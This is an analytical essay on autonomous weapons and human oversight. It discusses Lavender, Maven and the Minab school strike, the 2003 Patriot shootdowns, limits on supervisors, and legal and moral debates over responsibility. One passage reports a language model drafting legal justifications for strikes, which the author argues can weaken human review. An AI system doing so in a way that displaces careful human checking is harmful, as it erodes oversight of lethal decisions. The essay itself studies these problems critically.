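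Her proposal is most useful when the operator has no time to think. When an army has hours or days, as in planning a strike on a building, it can require both a certified weapon and a careful review of the target.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's Gospel and Lavender are decision-support systems, not weapons. Lavender gives Palestinians a percentage score for how likely they are to belong to a militant group, according to an investigation carried by the NZ Herald. In the same account, an intelligence analyst vets the software's recommendations, and a senior officer then enters the approved ones in a "target bank".

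Accounts differ on how thorough that vetting was. A reader of Bruce Schneier's post about the Israeli experiment, *AI for Military Support* (2026), quoted a passage from the paper that seems to conflict with its findings. The passage repeats reports that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the first weeks of the war, and that many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours.

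Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. They say the results reflected the confidence level commanders had chosen to accept. If so, much of the control lay with whoever set that level. A lower level puts more people on the list, including more who do not belong there, and the analyst who reviews a single name has no say in where the level is set.

According to an article in the legal magazine *JUSTICE*, the Israeli army's position is that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. The army's procedures require staff to confirm that each target is military and to reduce harm to civilians. The legal scholar Tal Mimran, quoted by AFCEA, likewise defends Gospel as a tool whose recommendations commanders are free to disregard. Both accounts describe the rules, but judging how much control the rules gave would require knowing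 how often reviewers refused a proposal and how many wrong ones they approved.

Shereshevsky is more worried about the number of targets. The law permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and armies have often left targets alone partly because they could not find or strike them all. In his example, human analysts might identify a hundred legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system produces fifty a day. Even if every approval were careful and lawful, the destruction would then be far greater than before, because approving targets one by one does not control how many are attacked in total. He offers this as theory, and admits that an army set on widespread destruction might have pursued it without the software.

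### Maven and the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 sources of data for US commanders and helps them choose and rank targets. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven used Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. Such drafts could weaken legal review, because a lawyer who receives a finished justification from the system that proposed the target has less reason to start from the evidence.

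On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

The fullest account, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), published in the Los Angeles Times, draws on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and the main intelligence database, which informed targeting, still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Walls had separated the school from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main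 database.

Preparing a list of proposed targets used to take staff hours. Before this attack, Maven reduced much of that work to minutes, but the administration's demand for an overwhelming first strike left less time to check the results. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to flag outdated information. The officials could not explain why. The command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site. A review by the team was not required, and it is unclear from the Los Angeles Times account whether one would have caught the error.

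Palantir replies that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that no evidence shows its software was to blame. Military Times reports that former military officials also blamed people, not AI, because people had supplied Maven with the stale data. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans keep the final authority over what to attack, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. Retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision in this case too, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

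All of this may be true, but it is not very reassuring. The database entry would have been just as wrong in a paper file. Maven probably changed how quickly such an entry could become a target, and how far people relied on someone or something else to have checked it. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some. It should help, as long as staff do not take the lack of a warning as proof that the target is sound.

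Certifying the weapon would not have prevented the strike at Minab. Cummings had cited the Tomahawk as a weapon that hits fixed targets more reliably than a pilot and errs only when people give it the wrong target. Her scheme also requires people to certify that the target is legitimate, and that step failed at Minab. She described a similar failure from 1999, when an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA supplied the wrong coordinates and the review missed the mistake.

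United Nations investigators concluded in September that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The Pentagon had still not published its own findings by 26 November 2026, according to Newsweek. Until it does, outsiders cannot know who approved the school as a target, how long they spent on it, or what information they had.

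## Can a supervisor stop a wrong attack in time?

With a human on the loop, an absent, distracted or cut-off supervisor lets the attack happen.

Suppose a weapon finds 100 targets, 10 of them wrong, and nobody is watching the screen for 20 of the 100. If the weapon needs approval to attack, none of those 20 attacks takes place, which on average prevents 2 wrong attacks but also 18 correct ones. If the supervisor can only veto attacks, all 20 go ahead, including the 2 wrong ones. Which outcome is worse depends on the weapon's job. A commander hunting missile launchers with a drone could probably accept 18 missed chances. For a ship under attack, those 18 targets might be incoming missiles.

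### A time budget for the veto

In an invented example, a missile flies towards a ship at 700 metres a second and the ship's radar detects it 14 km away. It will arrive in 14,000 ÷ 700 = 20 seconds. The defensive system takes 8 seconds to track and classify it, and an interceptor takes 5 seconds to reach it. That leaves 20 − 8 − 5 = 7 seconds for the supervisor to notice the alarm, work out whether the object is a missile and, if it is not, press the switch to stop the attack.

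| Invented case | Detected at | Speed | Time to arrival | Left for a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better radar | 28 km | 700 m/s | 40 s | 27 s |
| Starting case | 14 km | 700 m/s | 20 s | 7 s |
| Later detection | 10.5 km | 700 m/s | 15 s | 2 s |
| Faster missile | 14 km | 1,400 m/s | 10 s | None |

In the last row the system is too slow even without a supervisor, by three seconds.

The supervisor also has those seven seconds only if the weapon waits before firing. A weapon that fires as soon as it has classified the target still has time for a second shot if the first interceptor misses. Engineers who build in a pause for the supervisor give up that second shot.

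A few seconds can be enough to stop a wrong attack if the person in control is already paying attention. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) retells a case from the Kosovo war. On 17 April 1999, the crew of an American F-15E were steering a weapon towards a suspected radar in Serbia, using the infrared camera in the weapon's nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The crew were already watching the right picture because they were guiding the weapon by hand, and a mistaken abort would have wasted only one weapon. A supervisor who wrongly calls off an interceptor may be killed seconds later by the attack it was meant to stop.

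### The Tornado

Patriot is an American air-defence missile system. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. The first case was probably a failure of approval, although both are often described as failures of supervision.

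In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), explains that as the aircraft began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic IFF (identification friend or foe) challenge, got no reply, and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

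According to Scharre, the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a person approved the shot. The crew had about a minute to decide, compared with seven seconds in the invented example, but they had very little information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had not received the codes for one IFF signal that all the allied aircraft used. The Tornado's IFF also had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit.

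(The Ministry of Defence describes the battery as operating "autonomously", and FlightGlobal writes of an "autonomous mode". Both mean that the battery lacked its own links to headquarters, not that it fired by itself.)

The RAF's board of inquiry listed the computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles among the causes. Engineers had based them on missiles from all over the world, and the board thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. It also blamed the rules for firing in self-defence, the planning of aircraft routes, and the crew's training, which had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The system was in semi-automatic mode, so the crew would probably have saved the aircraft by waiting, because the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

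### The F/A-18

The second shootdown is a better test of a supervisor's veto, though accounts of it conflict. The more detailed account is in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by a US Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years and took part in the Army's later study of the accidents.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders left Patriot units in automatic mode but wanted a second look before any shot. They had the units put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". In effect, a person once again had to approve firing rather than veto it, but the approval was for the launcher and not for a particular target.

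On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battalion's defence ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the supposed target, it switched on its own seeker and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a missile, though Scharre treats this last step as possible rather than established. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

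In the official version, people ordered the shot. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) reports US Central Command's conclusion that two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command's summary does not explain how the operators mistook a jet for something much faster. Hawley's account explains the mistake by saying that they were looking at a false track and not at the jet. The summary may have misreported an order to get ready as an order to launch, but this is a guess.

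A Patriot operator can abort the missile even after launch. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because there had been enough evidence to abort, a judgment he calls hindsight. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted, so the recommendation was apparently not followed. Nobody has suggested that the abort function was broken. The crews had no reason to use it because they thought they were shooting at a real missile.

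### What changed after the shootdowns

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and probably stopped every one. But allied aircraft made some 41,000 flights in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. With so many friendly flights, even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft. In a third accident, an American F-16 pilot fired on and destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft. No one was killed in that attack.

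The board found that Patriot's "largely automatic" operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war. It recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

The Air Force had already gone further after the second shootdown, when it stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to ask permission, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. The restriction was still in place in 2017.

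The Army also began training crews on false alarms like those of 2003 and teaching them to question the computer's classification. Hawley was not satisfied, because training was not much longer than before, soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient, and the same kinds of error still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. The British recommendations focused more on procedures and equipment, including an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

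Crews still hit their own side's aircraft. In December 2024 the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a Navy F/A-18 and almost hit another, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. We can't draw conclusions about supervision from this incident alone, because a ship's crew can make the same mistake with a weapon they fire themselves.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

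The study Hawley worked on began with an email from the general in charge of the Army's air-defence school, who asked how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Psychologists have studied this problem since the Second World War, when Britain wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Norman Mackworth (1948) had people watch a pointer move round a blank clock face in small, regular jumps and report occasional double jumps. They missed around 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three. A bare clock face is duller than a radar screen, and a modern system sounds an alarm, so these percentages do not apply to Patriot. But performance declined so quickly that eight-hour shifts are still a concern.

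After an alarm, the supervisor must still understand what is going on. Hawley writes that people who have not been controlling the system are slower to notice that it has gone wrong and slower to take over, and that their skills fade from lack of use. He therefore thinks that more automation often calls for more training, contrary to what buyers tend to expect. He also warns that a supervised weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, because the crew can be out of the loop even while sitting at the controls.

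Bode and Watts (2021) find the same pattern more widely in *Meaning-less Human Control*, which catalogues 28 air-defence systems and studies accidents involving four. They argue that automation has moved operators from active control to passive supervision and left them with a job that is small but impossibly complex. They say a supervisor needs to understand how the system picks targets, know the wider situation, and be able to question the machine's choice. The crew that shot down the Tornado lacked at least knowledge of the wider situation. But accidents are a poor guide to how often supervision fails, because cases where a crew cancels a wrong engagement are rarely studied.

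### How many machines can one person supervise?

Researchers who study the control of robots use a simple formula for the number of machines one person can handle, which they call *fan-out*. If a machine can run alone for a time *N*, and each intervention takes a time *I*, then

fan-out = *N* / *I* + 1.

Suppose each drone can safely fly alone for 90 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention. While the first drone flies alone, the operator has time to attend to nine others, so the fan-out is 90 / 10 + 1 = 10.

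One operator can supervise ten drones only if they need attention one at a time. The operator is already busy every second, so any two alarms at once create a queue. Each drone takes ten seconds to deal with, so if all ten alarms sound together, the operator reaches the last drone after 90 seconds and finishes with it after 100. If each drone attacks 30 seconds after its alarm, the operator can deal with three, and the other seven attack unchecked. If each attacks after seven seconds, the operator cannot finish dealing with even one.

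A supervisor should also expect simultaneous alarms. Ten drones with the same software will tend to misread the same convoy of buses at the same moment, and an enemy who knows that alarms wait in a queue can set out decoys to fill it.

In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added waiting times to a simulation of one operator with several drones, and the number the operator could manage fell by up to 67%. The main cause was the time drones spent waiting because the operator had lost track of the situation, rather than the time they spent in the queue. Even when the drones ran by themselves and the operator stepped in only for exceptions, which is close to being on the loop, the number fell by 36%. The same cut would reduce the ten drones in the example to about six.

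A more recent field experiment seems to suggest otherwise. In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied one commander directing a mixed swarm of flying and ground robots at a US military training site. The commander's estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions.

A swarm commander gives a task to a group of machines, which divide the work among themselves, so the commander doesn't need to spend 10 seconds on each one. That is a good way to search a town, but the experiment doesn't show that the same commander could check 100 proposed attacks. It measured workload and completed missions, not how many wrong attacks the commander would have caught, and it followed only one practised person.

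Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, thinks that larger and faster swarms will make human reasoning impossible or nearly impossible. He wants designers to slow such weapons down until people can think and apply the law while using them. The field experiment counts against the broadest version of his claim, since the commander was clearly reasoning about something. His worry is much harder to answer for individual attacks. His remedy is more realistic for weapons that attack than for weapons that defend, because an army will not slow its defences below the speed of incoming missiles.

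### Where supervision still helps

Defence against missiles is the best case for a human on the loop. According to Horowitz and Scharre, at least 30 countries have supervised weapons that protect ships, vehicles or bases, and armies have used them for decades with little dispute over their legality. Even Hawley, despite what he saw with Patriot, supports a high level of automation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles. Operators who checked every shot would be overwhelmed, and he considers it a mistake to trust the machine too little, as well as too much.

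A supervisor who is too late to stop the first wrong attack may still prevent the second. This is Scharre's main argument for keeping a person involved. He measures a weapon's danger by the damage it could do after it starts to go wrong and before someone can correct it. Suppose a drone with six missiles begins to mistake friendly radars for enemy ones. If nobody can intervene, it can fire all six. If a supervisor needs a minute after the first hit to understand the mistake and stop the drone, they save five radars when it fires every ten minutes, but probably none when it fires every ten seconds.

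A supervisor may also need more than a minute. Scharre describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve had stuck open. A weapon's supervisor has an easier task in one respect, since they can switch off a drone that is attacking the wrong radars without knowing why it is doing so. Switching off an air-defence battery during a missile attack is a harder decision, because the battery would also stop intercepting the incoming missiles.

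The Patriot record only partly supports Scharre's argument. People did halt the system before it could shoot down more aircraft, and he is probably right that an unsupervised Patriot would have hit more. But the first halt did not prevent the second shootdown ten days later, and an order from the Air Force, not a supervisor's veto, finally ended the danger.

Limits set in advance can prevent some wrong attacks that a supervisor would be too slow to stop. Narrower criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles might have spared the Tornado however long its attackers took to think, and the Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. C-RAM, the American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells over military bases, sets such limits while it operates. Scharre writes that it automatically marks out a no-fire sector around each friendly aircraft, and that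 an operator then confirms that the target is a rocket or a shell before the gun fires. The sector protects the aircraft even if the operator is slow or mistaken, but only if the system has identified the aircraft as friendly, so a Tornado whose IFF had failed might not be protected.

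## Can the attack be lawful, and who answers for it?

Limits such as C-RAM's no-fire sectors also have a legal purpose. When a weapon picks the specific target, nobody judges that attack as it happens, so its users have to meet most of their legal duties beforehand.

### Lawful weapons and unlawful attacks

Schmitt and Thurnher argue in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that critics of autonomous weapons confuse whether a weapon is unlawful in itself with whether a particular use of it is unlawful. Some weapons, such as biological ones, are unlawful whatever the target, while others, such as rifles, are lawful even though a soldier can use them to commit a crime. The Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War were also lawful weapons. They were too inaccurate to hit a military target inside a city, so firing them at cities was unlawful, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in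 open desert.

By the same reasoning, an autonomous weapon that could not tell a soldier from a civilian would be lawful against a tank formation in a remote desert, as long as it could not stray. It would be unlawful in itself if engineers built it for use in cities. Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught at the US Naval War College, conclude that existing law is strong enough and that a ban is unjustified.

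Human Rights Watch concluded in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons appeared unable to meet the law's main requirements, and called for a ban. The Red Cross makes a narrower legal case for ruling out autonomous weapons that target people. It argues that protecting civilians and wounded or surrendering fighters requires humans to make "difficult and highly contextual" judgments about a specific attack.

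Legal reviews of new weapons settle only part of this dispute. According to Schmitt and Thurnher, reviewers examine a weapon's normal, expected use and generally leave out proportionality and precautions, which depend on the circumstances of each attack. The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, which requires such reviews, but its policy calls for one review before formal development and another before troops receive the weapon. Significant modifications also need a review. If a reviewer approves a drone for use in deserts, the commander must still judge whether it may be launched over a town. In the invented figures given earlier, the share of wrong attacks rose from 2% in the desert to 91% in the town.

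### Distinction: what does the attacker have to recognise?

Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, use the example of a civilian truck parked where enemy forces are operating to break distinction down into four tasks. A soldier or a machine must recognise that the object is a vehicle, that it is a truck rather than a tank, that it is a civilian truck, and that it carries building supplies rather than ammunition. The first three tasks are mostly object recognition. The fourth may be impossible from a picture, since ammunition and cement look much alike under a tarpaulin.

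In Trabucco and Heller's second case, women are cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where enemy forces have attacked before. The attacker has to recognise that the women are wearing civilian clothes with no military emblem, that they are cutting grass rather than digging positions, and that they are holding sickles rather than rifles. Tired or frightened soldiers could get any of these wrong. Trabucco and Heller note that friendly fire caused 24% of American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War. They call for research that compares soldiers and machines task by task, and don't claim that machines already do better.

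Heller argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that the law also requires less inference about people's intentions than many critics suppose. An enemy soldier in uniform is a lawful target even when asleep. If he raises his hands or waves a white flag, attacking him becomes unlawful, even if the other side suspects a trick. A machine could in principle look for these signs.

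Human Rights Watch offered a harder example, in which a frightened mother runs after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier might recognise that she is afraid and the children are playing, while a machine might register two armed people and a third running towards it. Heller accepts that a human would understand the scene better than a machine if the guns looked real and the mother shouted nothing that revealed they were toys. But he argues that a more realistic soldier, who has not slept for 36 hours, is terrified and has recently seen a close friend die, may well shoot the children.

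That is a reasonable picture of a soldier, but Heller is more generous to machines. In a reply in the same journal, *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), Schwarz and Renic point out that his figure of nearly 95% for a system that recognises weapons comes from a promotional video for a product meant for places like shopping malls and hotels. Another of his figures, 94.78%, is for sorting photographs of consumer goods. Recognition software keeps improving, but neither figure is evidence of how a weapon would perform in smoke, against people trying to deceive it.

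### Proportionality and precautions

Proportionality requires estimates of both civilian harm and military advantage, and Schmitt and Thurnher think a machine could estimate the civilian harm. American forces already calculate likely civilian casualties from a weapon's precision and blast, the buildings nearby, and the chance that people are inside them. Military advantage is harder to calculate because it depends on the state of the war. For example, destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops gives a greater advantage than destroying the same tank far from the front.

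They propose that people set a ceiling in advance. Suppose the commander of the imaginary drone decides that destroying a missile launcher would justify at most two expected civilian deaths. The drone then holds its fire whenever its own estimate is higher. If nobody can adjust the ceiling after launch, Schmitt and Thurnher say it must be very conservative.

Even a sensible ceiling can fail. The drone may undercount the civilians because it cannot see into a house. A ceiling that was right at launch may also be too high 40 minutes later. If the launcher has fired its last missile by then, destroying it gains much less, and two deaths may be excessive. The drone would still attack, because it would calculate the same civilian harm as before.

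Heller answers that human attackers have this problem too. A cruise missile can fly for 15 minutes, and civilians may arrive in that time. But the Harpy can fly for nine hours, and the person who launches a cruise missile at least knows where it is going.

The duty of precautions affects the choice of weapon. Schmitt and Thurnher conclude that using an autonomous weapon is unlawful if a human-controlled one would do the job equally well, with less harm to civilians and no significant extra risk to its operator. Conversely, Heller thinks the law would require a state to use the autonomous weapon if it would cause less civilian harm. Jamming can therefore affect whether using an autonomous weapon is lawful, because a commander whose piloted drones cannot reach the target no longer has a human-controlled alternative.

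Attackers must also treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that engineers could set a threshold of doubt above which the weapon would not attack, and note that a machine has no life to protect and could hold its fire until someone shoots at it. The duty to call off a wrong attack is harder to meet, because a weapon that nobody can recall will cancel an attack only for reasons its program can detect.

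### Which judgments go stale?

Applied to the imaginary drone, the duties come apart into judgments that last for different lengths of time.

| Question | What the commander can settle before launch | What may have changed by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Is this kind of object a military objective? | A missile launcher is one by nature | Usually nothing |
| Is this particular object a launcher? | How sure the software must be | The commander has never seen the object |
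| Is the crew surrendering? | Nothing about this crew | They may have raised their hands |
| What would destroying it gain? | Its value in the battle at launch | It may have run out of missiles |
| How many civilians are nearby? | The usual traffic in the area | A bus may have stopped |
| Would another weapon do less harm? | What is available at launch | A piloted drone may be free |

Schmitt and Thurnher accept that the longer it has been since a person last programmed the weapon, the less reasonable it generally was to launch it. A time limit on the search therefore helps make the attack lawful.

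Schmitt and Thurnher also write that humans are never really "out of the loop", because people choose where to send the weapon and what values to program into it. That describes the first row of the table well, but it is much less convincing for a crew that surrenders in the fiftieth minute. They are right that some autonomous attacks can be lawful, particularly at sea and against objects that are military by nature. The Red Cross has the better argument about weapons that target people, because a person's legal status can change in seconds.

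### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that if an autonomous weapon kills people whom the law protects, there might be nobody we could fairly blame. He was writing about weapons with advanced AI that really choose their own targets, and he considered three candidates for blame.

1. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong target, in which case the army accepted the risk. If the weapon learns and chooses for itself, its programmers also did not determine its choice, much as parents do not determine what their grown-up children do.
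2. The commander sent the weapon into battle, and armies do hold commanders responsible for weapons that miss. But the more the weapon chooses for itself, the less the commander's order explains what it did, and the less fair it is to blame the commander.
3. The machine made the choice, but nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.

Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because somebody must be able to answer for deaths in war.

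The argument from limited initiative is an objection to what he says about the commander. If the weapon only pursues an aim people gave it, within limits people set, it has not made the kind of choice that would relieve the commander of blame. Heller holds that autonomous weapons execute targeting rules and do not "decide" at all, so whenever one kills, a human has decided to kill.

Sparrow allowed for this answer. Heller notes that Sparrow accepted in 2007 that the autonomous weapons of the day were comparable to other long-range weapons. Sparrow later wrote that we might see a robot as a tool that one person uses to try to kill another, even though it is not yet settled who that other person is. The responsibility gap he describes therefore arises only with a machine that has more initiative than any weapon known to be in service.

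### Is the person who activated the weapon always responsible?

Calling the weapon a tool works well for deliberate crimes. Someone who programs a drone to hunt ambulances is as guilty as someone who shoots at them. Schmitt and Thurnher add that an operator commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack by sending a weapon that can't tell civilians from fighters into an area where the two are mixed. In other cases, a criminal court has to establish both that a person activated the weapon and what that person intended or knew.

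Suppose the drone attacks a harvester because mud and low sunlight changed the harvester's outline so that the software scored it as a launcher, and testing had not revealed the problem. Nobody intended the attack or knew of the risk. Heller admits that nobody would then be criminally responsible, but he says the same is true of human error. A soldier who attacks an ambulance because he honestly mistakes it for a tank has not committed a war crime, even if his belief was grossly negligent. Heller therefore asks whether autonomous weapons would make blameless errors more often than soldiers do.

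He is right to ask for that comparison, but an army can question a soldier and take him off duty, while a flaw in recognition software is present in every copy of the weapon. Victims have some claim even when no individual is guilty, because Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do, and that party may have to pay compensation for violations.

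Recklessness means acting despite knowing of a serious risk. A commander who heard that the drone had hit a tractor on Monday, and launched the same drone over the same farms on Tuesday, could hardly claim not to have known the risk. According to Heller, recklessness is sometimes enough for a war crime under customary international law, while the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. The result could therefore depend on which court hears the case.

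Whether an error was foreseeable also depends on how specifically one describes it. Anyone who knew the drone's false-alarm rate and had counted the farm vehicles could foresee that it would probably hit one of them, though not that it would hit this tractor at ten past four. In the invented starting case, about half of all attacks were wrong, and a commander who knew that could not call each wrong attack an accident. But a legal test based on what people actually knew gives them a reason not to find out the false-alarm rate.

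Several people may have contributed to what went wrong, as they did when the Patriot battery shot down the Tornado. Critics call this the problem of many hands. Heller thinks the involvement of several people could even help a prosecutor, because one of them may have known enough to be held liable. In his example, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it didn't know it could make this mistake, but the programmer did. Heller would hold the programmer liable for aiding and abetting a war crime.

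Schmitt and Thurnher disagree, calling it "spurious" to suggest that designers could be accountable unless they specifically designed the weapon to commit a war crime. Heller's view seems fairer, but his reliance on accomplice liability is doubtful. An accomplice normally assists someone else's crime, and in his example the officer committed none. A prosecutor might have to argue that the programmer committed the crime through an innocent officer.

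Command responsibility makes commanders liable for crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. Proving that a commander should have known is easier than proving that they knew. But Heller explains that nearly all scholars agree a weapon cannot be the subordinate, since it cannot commit a crime. If a human operator commits a crime with the weapon, the operator's commander may be liable under this rule. If the weapon kills protected people and no human had a guilty state of mind, there is no crime for the commander to prevent or punish.

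Treating the weapon as a tool can protect a careless commander. If a human subordinate had deliberately killed the same people, a commander who should have foreseen the killings could be liable. The machine has too little initiative to share the blame, but that does not mean a court can convict anyone.

### What makes human control meaningful?

The campaign group Article 36, named after the rule on weapons reviews, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report about British weapons, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). By 2014 the phrase was central to the UN discussions. Supporters and critics of autonomous weapons could both accept it, partly because nobody had settled what it required.

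One demanding version of human control, from ICRAC, requires that the person in control be fully aware of the target area, have enough time to deliberate, and be able to stop the attack quickly. The operator of a Harpy would fail at least the first requirement.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different account in 2018, which does not require anyone to watch the weapon. Liu and Xu explain that it builds on a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for what they do if they act through a process that responds to reasons and that is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this into two conditions:

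- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter for those reasons. The "system" includes the crew and its procedures as well as the machine.
- **Tracing:** what the system does can be traced back to at least one person who understands what it can do and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

The Tornado case shows how tracking differs from asking who pressed a button. The coalition wanted the Patriot battery to destroy enemy missiles and spare allied aircraft. The Tornado was an allied aircraft on its way home, which was an excellent reason not to fire. Tracking fails because, without a working identification signal or a direct link to headquarters, the battery could not respond to that reason.

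Tracing is less clear. The crew authorised the shot and presumably knew they would have to answer for it, but they do not seem to have understood how broad the system's criteria for an enemy missile were. The engineers understood the criteria but had not adapted them to a war against Iraq. If nobody understood enough, tracing fails too, and there was no meaningful human control over the shot even though a person approved it.

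A weapon might also meet both conditions with nobody watching it. Heller describes the Mark 46, a torpedo in service since the 1960s. A helicopter can fire it after a sonar contact, and it then seeks out any submarine within range. If the commander knows the torpedo well and has good reason to think that every submarine there is hostile, it probably meets both conditions. But the conditions do not specify how many reasons a weapon must respond to, and no weapon responds to all of them.

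Heller rejects meaningful human control as a requirement because the person exercising it in battle has the same biases and fatigue as any soldier. He prefers Cummings's idea of certifying targets and weapons beforehand, since people who program and activate weapons can usually think calmly. That is an advantage, but they can think calmly because they decide well before the attack, and the earlier they decide, the more the situation can change. For example, staff who were not in combat had records that still listed the school at Minab as a military site.

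### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing "control" with "command", using mission command as their model. They argue that "control" assumes machines have little autonomy and people manage every step, an assumption that will fit armies less well as each soldier directs more robots. In the Australian military doctrine they draw on, command consists of responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership, while control is a narrower authority over how others carry out orders.

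The word suits a Harpy's operator, who sets an aim and some limits and then leaves the weapon to act. But mission command also depends on mutual trust and on subordinates who notice when their orders no longer fit the situation. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several of its principles. The new term could also suggest that the weapon is a subordinate who shares responsibility, the mistake that the tool argument corrects.

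### Does being killed by a machine violate human dignity?

Some critics would object to an autonomous weapon even if it followed the law perfectly. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, wrote that a machine "without morality or mortality" cannot give a decision to use force the weight it deserves, even if it is more accurate than a person. The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argue that such a weapon treats its victim as an object, a data point in a process that does not understand what it means to take a life.

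Heller replies that much of modern warfare would fail this test. The crew of a B-52 bomber at 25,000 feet does not see the people below as individuals. American drones have carried out "signature strikes" on groups of men whose identities nobody knew, because their behaviour matched a pattern. He also doubts that victims would care whether a human or a machine attacked them. Someone hit by a shell can't tell which one fired it, and might prefer an accurate machine to a frightened soldier with poor aim. His main complaint is that the objection would forbid autonomous weapons even if they saved civilian lives.

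Schwarz and Renic defend the moral objections as a group, without a separate argument about dignity. They say critics are concerned that a machine takes over a role that used to rest on human judgment, and that this concern does not require believing that soldiers are good or that machines decide as people do. Heller had pointed to soldiers who fire at a suspected position to make the enemy reveal himself, without knowing whom they might hit. Schwarz and Renic answer that such a soldier still understands what a human target is and what it means to kill one, which no machine does.

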